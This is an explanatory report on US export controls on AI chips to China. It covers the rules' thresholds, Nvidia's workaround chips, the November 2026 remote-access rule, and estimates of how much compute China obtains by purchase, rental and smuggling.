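# Do AI chip export controls restrain a rival, and do they risk escalation?

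## What chip export controls are and what they might restrain

Chip export controls are government rules that bar firms from supplying advanced computer chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries without a licence. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, because these chips perform most of the computation used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and grants or refuses licences. The Biden administration introduced the controls and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. The Trump administration eased one part in January 2026, then in November 2026 extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres.

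People who argue about whether the controls work often have different goals in mind. Some want China to have weaker AI, some want the Chinese government to behave differently, and others want everyone to develop AI more slowly. A policy could achieve any one of these goals without the others.

### Why a few firms can withhold computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, engineers have a computer compare the model's output with examples, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Almost all of this computation is multiplication, which thousands of specialised chips do in parallel for weeks or months. The finished model also needs chips to produce each answer it gives a user. This processing power is usually called compute.

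Chips are easier to control than training methods or data because they are physical goods made in factories, while methods can be published and data can be sent as files. *Beyond Chips*, a briefing from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, credits China with advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, and describes compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and controllable. It cites figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index showing that US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's share was 67 percent, Google's 18 and Amazon's 11. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had a small but growing share.

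Nvidia designs its chips in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can print the finest patterns. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips and delivers data quickly enough to keep the AI chip busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

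Each of these is a choke point, a stage of a supply chain that one country or a few firms control and can close to others. Toolmaking is nearly as concentrated as chip design. American Action Forum names five large toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. The choke point in memory looks less secure. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, South Korean and US firms have a near monopoly on the ordinary memory that goes into HBM, but China went from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world memory market in a five-year push. US rules have covered HBM itself only since December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in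 *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, interpreted that change as an attempt to prevent workarounds.

The US government can regulate Nvidia and Micron directly. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, it has relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have worked with it since 2022 to keep critical tools from China, according to American Action Forum. It also claims authority over some foreign-made chips, and the November 2026 rule doesn't change that, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If an allied government doesn't cooperate, its firms can fill the orders that American firms have to refuse.

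Export controls also depend on firms recognising the customers they are supposed to turn away. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets (the pieces of silicon that go into a larger processor) for its own AI chips, and TSMC stopped when it discovered the fraud. CSIS thinks chipmaking machines are easier to withhold than chips. The machines are heavy, built in small lots, and hard to move, install and maintain, whereas chips are made by the million and fit in a suitcase.

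### Control, sanction, embargo, blockade

Writers on this subject often swap these four words, though they differ in purpose and in how much force stands behind them.

An export control forbids anyone to supply a named good, technology or service abroad without a government licence, so it need not be a ban. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume refusal when companies applied to sell Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and similar chips to China. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it announced that it would consider these applications case by case. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, though the approved sales may not all have been completed.

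An economic sanction restricts trade or finance to punish a government or change its conduct. For example, the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves abroad after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. An export control is also a sanction if the government imposing it has either of these aims.

An embargo is a ban on trade with a country, either in one good or in all goods. The United States has an arms embargo on China, under which it refuses export licences for weapons, military equipment and military services, with narrow exceptions. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) points out that the chip controls cover the countries on the arms-embargo list. When Washington refuses every licence for a class of chip, the control amounts to an embargo on those chips.

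A naval blockade uses warships to stop vessels from reaching or leaving an enemy's ports, as Britain did to Germany from 1914. It applies to every country's ships, under threat of gunfire, and counts as an act of war. An embargo binds the firms of the governments that declare it, and those governments enforce it with fines and prison. A company waiting for parts may face much the same shortage under either.

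### What officials have said the controls are for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the controls' purpose three weeks before the first rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a technology conference that the United States had followed a "sliding scale" in key technologies, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

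Under a sliding scale, older chips can go on sale once the rival is two generations behind. If the goal is instead to keep as large a lead as possible, that goal gives no reason ever to relax the controls while the rival still wants the chips.

The October 2022 rules followed that logic. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarises their aim as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. CSIS, drawing on work by its researcher Greg Allen, describes the strategy as a sequence in which the US first cuts off high-end chips. China will then try to make its own, so the US also cuts off chip design software and chipmaking machines. China will then try to build the machines, so the US cuts off the Western components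 for those too.

Official notices since then have focused mostly on weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gave Chinese military modernisation as the concern. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) cited both AI and the next generation of weapon systems as reasons to "further impair" Chinese chipmaking.

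The November 2026 rule has a longer list of dangers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", which an executive order made the US government's official term for AI. The rule aims to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, because such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Its licence requirement for data centres exempts systems that recommend products or posts to shoppers and social media users, on the ground that these do not pose the same threat. On paper, then, the rule targets a kind of AI and not the Chinese economy at large. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*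 (2026), states the narrower purpose of stopping companies from getting around the existing controls by renting access to chips.

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) puts it more simply than the official texts do, describing a country trying to keep its edge over a rival. President Trump has talked about that edge as a matter of time. He said in an interview that week that he would allow sales of Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips more advanced than the H200, in two or three years. He imagined the announcement as "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His interview remarks are not a rule, but they are very close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had declared obsolete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a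 compatible position the same week. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), while sales of older chips to China could still be licensed.

Nvidia long argued for the opposite policy, selling American chips to China so that China would depend on the United States. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* rejects this argument because China already relies on those chips and is still investing heavily in replacements.

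The stated purpose of a control is also not always the motive for it. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the November rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* also reported that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule for protecting American leadership in the race, and both accounts could be right.

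### Three meanings of restraint

Most of these statements describe denial, which means keeping a rival from having a capability, regardless of what the rival wants or decides. The evidence for it would be physical and technical: how many chips China has and how far its best models trail American ones. Denial can also be partial. The American Action Forum notes that the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc delayed the bloc's technology but didn't prevent it. The Forum advises policymakers to expect controls to slow China rather than stop it.

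Coercion is the use of threats or harm to make someone choose differently. It needs a demand, and the target has to believe that the pressure will end if it complies. The November rule contains a clear case aimed at countries other than China. The bureau warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. A demand on Beijing is much harder to find. There was a modest one in an October 2022 measure, which let Washington tighten restrictions on companies whose governments blocked American inspectors from checking how they used the goods. None of the official statements above names a change in Chinese policy that would end the controls. NDTV Profit reported that China's Foreign Ministry nonetheless called the November rule economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry. The ministry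 was using "coercion" more broadly, to mean any deliberate economic injury.

Sullivan's speech doesn't clearly separate denial from coercion either. He praised the 2022 technology restrictions on Russia for showing that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, degrade their forces on the battlefield. Degrading those forces is denial, but imposing costs might be coercion or just punishment, depending on whether anyone offers to lift the restrictions.

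Denial and coercion can conflict. A government using export controls to coerce must be willing to sell the chips once it gets what it asked for, while a government using them to deny must keep refusing whatever the other side offers. A government that wants a lead "as large as possible" has very little to bargain with, since every chip it sells as a reward shortens the lead.

The third meaning is giving the leader time to slow down. Suppose a leading American developer wants to spend six months testing a model before it builds a stronger one. If the best Chinese model is three months behind, the developer may lose its lead during the pause. If it is two years behind, the developer gives up a quarter of its lead and stays in front. On this view, export controls are worth having because they let the leader be cautious without falling behind. The officials above do not give this as their reason,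 and it is in tension with Sullivan's standard, because a government that wants the largest possible lead will not want to give any of it up. Even if denial succeeded completely, the policy could still fail on this view if American developers went on at full speed.

Huawei's recent history shows how the three differ. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut the company off from US technology, including chips, and by CSIS's account it seemed headed for irreversible decline. Anyone judging the policy as denial in 2020 could have called it a success. By 2024 Huawei was launching products with advanced chips again, and its Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only 5 from elsewhere. The cutoff also led Huawei to start reducing its dependence on American suppliers, the opposite of what anyone hoping to turn China away from technological self-reliance would have wanted. The policy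 did disrupt one company for about five years, and the value of that disruption depends on what the United States wanted the time for.

### Two costs

Whatever they achieve, the controls have two drawbacks besides lost sales for American firms. The first is harm to people. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that advanced chips can serve AI for medical diagnosis as well as the modelling of nuclear explosions, so a rule that keeps them from weapons laboratories may also keep them from hospitals. CSIS also reports that the first rounds of controls led to price spikes for some devices and job cuts in China's chip industry.

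The second drawback is escalation, in which each side answers the other's last measure with a harsher one. Beijing threatened countermeasures within days of the November rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, who thought a major escalation of the technology war was still possible despite a friendly summit that same week. The worry extends beyond trade to war, since a government that expects to fall steadily behind might decide to fight while it still can. If that danger is real, it would grow as the controls became more effective, because a control that barely slowed China would give Beijing little reason to fear waiting.

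## How the rules decide which chips are blocked

An American firm may need a licence to sell an AI chip abroad, depending on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, where the buyer's parent company is based, whether the buyer is on a blacklist, and what the buyer will do with the chip. If the firm needs a licence, the sale also depends on how officials treat the application. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security has revised its rules on every one of these points, often because companies had found a lawful way around the previous version.

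### Measuring a chip

US rules sort controlled goods into numbered entries. In October 2022 the bureau created entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Today a chip lands in 3A090 mainly because of its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

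Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. A chip typically performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length gives about the same score for both. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the zeros, but the official measure uses the lower speed.

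The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), blocked a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and links to neighbouring chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because the thousands of chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, and a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. But a company could avoid the rule by staying under either limit. Nvidia cut the H100's link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to about 400, left its 8-bit arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800.

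In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip falls into 3A090 if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92
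- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For chips that meet only the third or fourth condition, an exporter could notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a full licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this the "grey zone". The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, and Nvidia used the same design for the other three chips here.

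| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result under the October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below every limit |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor. Its memory is larger and faster, but TPP does not measure memory.

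The density condition is meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful design into several small chips, each under 4,800, for the customer to recombine. Small, fast chips have a high density, so the second condition covers them.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a large, slow chip. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia could hardly have raised the TPP further. Lithography machines can't print a single piece of silicon much larger than 858 square millimetres, and a chip of that size with a TPP of 2,400 would have a density of 2.8, high enough for the third condition to block it. Because the rules no longer tested link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second.

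In the 2023 revision, the bureau also extended the licence requirement to groups totalling 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, because chips had been reaching China through third countries.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US export law covers goods that originate in the United States or leave from it. It also covers foreign goods with enough American content, normally 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for countries under heavier sanctions, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. A chip designed by a Chinese company and made in Taiwan might contain no American parts.

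The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of US software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is the product of US technology. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* notes that the rule applies even to goods with no US-origin content. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so TSMC needs a US licence to make a sufficiently powerful chip for a Chinese customer. According to The National Law Review, a foreign-made 3A090 chip stays under US rules even when someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

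The US government can't inspect every order placed with Taiwanese foundries, so it makes the foundries responsible for knowing their customers. This is difficult because a foundry may not know how a customer will combine the pieces it makes or, as with Huawei's shell companies, who the customer really is. Since January 2025, the rules have presumed that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090 unless the foundry can show otherwise, for example by showing that an approved company designed it. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers of advanced chips in some friendly countries, notably Israel, will face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

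The Entity List restricts supplies to named foreign companies and institutions, whatever a chip's performance. Nobody may supply them with items covered by US rules without a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In December 2024 the bureau added 140 names, mostly Chinese, but also some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean. It marked 16 listed companies "Footnote 5", which applies a separate foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a foreign firm may need a US licence to supply them with chipmaking equipment made using US technology, even if the equipment will only be a part in something they have ordered.

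A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. On 29 September 2025 the bureau tried to fix this with the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. About six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, the bureau suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, as Swanson (2025) reported in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. The listed companies themselves remained restricted throughout.

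### Chipmaking tools and memory

The October 2022 rules also required licences for certain chipmaking tools, and for American citizens and residents who help Chinese plants make advanced chips. The requirement for people took effect on 12 October, nine days before some of the limits on goods. The rules cut Chinese factories off from experienced engineers as well as equipment.

In October 2023 the bureau extended its controls to more of the tools used to make chips below a 16-nanometre threshold. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Mondaq reads the extension as an attempt to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

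The December 2024 package, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the bureau's claim of jurisdiction to certain foreign-made tools bound for China. Mondaq reports that for some of these tools, the bureau removed the minimum share of American content required for US jurisdiction. One US-made chip in a machine's control system can be enough. Companies headquartered in some allied countries received exemptions, so the controls on them still depend on their own governments.

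The same package introduced the control on HBM, entry 3A090.c. It restricts memory that can deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a limit low enough to cover the HBM then in production. The entry applies to memory sold separately, not memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese buyers could therefore no longer order HBM from Samsung, but for a few more months they could still lawfully buy the H20, which came with 96 gigabytes of it.

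### The Diffusion rule and the H20

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to regulate the worldwide supply of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion rule, divided countries into three groups. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries such as China had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, got national caps on total TPP. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the scheme to Allied rationing in the First World War. With special certification, a data-centre company from a capped country could have more than six times the amount otherwise available to the whole country.

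Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The bureau did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

The Diffusion rule had also created the first export control on model weights, covering the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The rescission removed that control. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to the models of Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, but through a separate order. Such an order controls what the chips produce and does not depend on TPP.

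The H20's export status also changed during 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in supercomputers. The H20 met every numerical limit in the regulations, and no published limit had changed. The bureau instead used its power to notify a single company by letter that particular goods need a licence. In July the government reversed course and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

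### The terms for the H200

The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP and more than three times the 4,800 limit. When the Trump administration decided to let China buy the H200, it kept the limit but changed how officials review license applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the TPP threshold just above that chip. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

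An applicant must meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that product to customers in the United States. American orders must come first, and the exports must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must test samples there before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name any remote users who belong to companies in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. The bureau expected about 100 extra licence applications a year as a result.

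The cap is looser than it may sound because it rises with domestic sales. For every two chips of a given model sold at home, it allows one more to be sold in China.

The 25 percent charge comes from a separate measure, a tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026 on imports of this class of chip. Chips that stay in the United States for uses such as data centres are exempt. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the government collects the tariff when it arrives. The charge is probably applied to imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

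The relaxation is also limited to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, the bureau still starts from a presumption of refusal.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could apparently avoid these controls by renting computing power instead of buying chips. The October 2023 rules barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't say whether renting out a chip's processing power counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier official guidance that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because nothing is shipped to the user. So Chinese firms used data centres in other countries, and Southeast Asian countries rose in the rankings of chip importers, according to the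 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The remote-access rule, released for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and in force from 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Law firms that have analysed the text, Holland & Knight among them, give the threshold as more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". That is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved, and at 15,832 each it works out like this:

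12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre could rent out up to 757 H100s without crossing the limit. This threshold is low, since large training runs use many thousands of chips. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

Several provisions are meant to stop people from splitting or disguising their use. The threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single pool. It also covers indirect customers, such as a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one. If a data centre's operator can't or won't identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew. The National Law Review adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies.

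The exemption for recommendation systems covers only systems that rank, filter or suggest products and content and do nothing else. It excludes any system that generates new content, and the supplier must file a report.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule does not cover HBM sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

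The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption doesn't apply to the rental control, which also covers American-owned data centres. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as newly covered, with an exception for preapproved companies.

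The bureau may not have the power to do all this. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit authority over cloud services, but WilmerHale notes that Congress never passed the bill. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 wording already covered buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf, as well as data centres where such a company is the main remote user. It invites firms that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals "contestable", and a court might well agree, given the earlier guidance.

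Two other bills would extend the controls. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, so that officials could notice when a chip sold to Malaysia turned up in China. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools, and would apply US rules to those governments' companies if they didn't. Both bills were still pending in early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

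### What a performance threshold leaves out

A limit on each chip's performance does not limit how many chips someone can buy. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, more than one H100, and their fast links make them fairly easy to use together. They cost more to buy, house and power than a single H100, so the limit makes computing power more expensive, but a buyer with enough money can still get it.

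The aggregate threshold of November 2026 only partly deals with this. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. It would struggle to train a single large model on chips spread across those sites, but it could run many copies of a finished model without much trouble. The threshold also applies to capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A company renting 700 H100s for a year gets 36 times as much computing as one renting 1,000 for a week, but only the one-week rental needs a licence.

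TPP also poorly predicts how well a chip runs a finished model. When a model writes an answer, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, roughly 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350, so it does this work much better than its TPP suggests. The January 2026 rule includes a memory limit, but the limit is high enough that the H200 falls within it.

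An H100 has the same TPP whether an online shop or a weapons laboratory uses it, so measuring the hardware can't show what a buyer will do with it. For this reason, the bureau also has end-use rules, which it has used since October 2022, when it restricted items intended for supercomputers in China. These rules apply when the seller knows, or has reason to know, what the buyer intends, so a buyer planning a restricted use has an incentive to hide it from the seller.

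## How much computing power China still gets

Chinese companies get AI chips in four ways: they buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in other countries' data centres, and buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. No official count covers all four, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, indictments, customs records and press reports.

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the four sources and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its existing models, and got nearly the same answer. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor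 of ten.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. To count other chips in this unit, researchers divide a chip's speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's speed, then multiply by the number of chips, as explained in *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. A hundred H20s count as 15 H100-equivalents. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, and this omission makes a big difference to some of the totals below.

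### Legal purchases

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before October 2022 without a separate Chinese version.

| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
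|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |

Nearly half of this compute came from the H20. The H20's memory is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100's, so 1.5 million H20s equal roughly 1.8 million H100s by memory speed, eight times their rating in the table. China is therefore better supplied for running models than for training them, which a total in H100-equivalents does not show.

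A larger purchase may be on the way. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The export rules require each card to score below 4,800 TPP, or 0.3 of an H100, so the whole order could add up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, about twice all the purchases in the table. But these are orders and not deliveries, and graphics cards usually lack the fast links that large training runs need.

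### What became of the H200

The H200 could have been a much bigger source. It has the same TPP as an H100, so the nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips that Washington had approved by May 2026 amounted to almost twice everything China had bought legally before. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

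The technology publication The Information reported in July, according to CNA, that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy only limited numbers of H200 chips for training models. The total might be fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running models.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

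CNA, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. Running the whole stockpile would therefore take around 840 megawatts.

Nvidia then stopped shipping AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent.

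At around $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion in sales would pay for about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in the stockpile. Perhaps Nvidia hasn't yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, but none of these reports explains the gap.

Shipments could also resume. About a week after Kress's announcement, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reported that President Trump had pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, the industry's most vocal advocate of selling to China. Until then, H200s had probably given the mainland fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of Beijing's import policy, as the US had already granted licences.

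### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points and combined the results.

For the export end, Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and investigative journalism. These cases covered about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two of them make up almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.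 Epoch AI adjusted the total downward because courts haven't tested most of these allegations and the Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.

It then adjusted for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, so each documented chip represents four diverted ones. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

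For the Chinese end of the trade, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

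The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught about as often. The bottom of the range is much firmer, because a total near 290,000 would mean that journalists and prosecutors had already found nearly all the smuggling.

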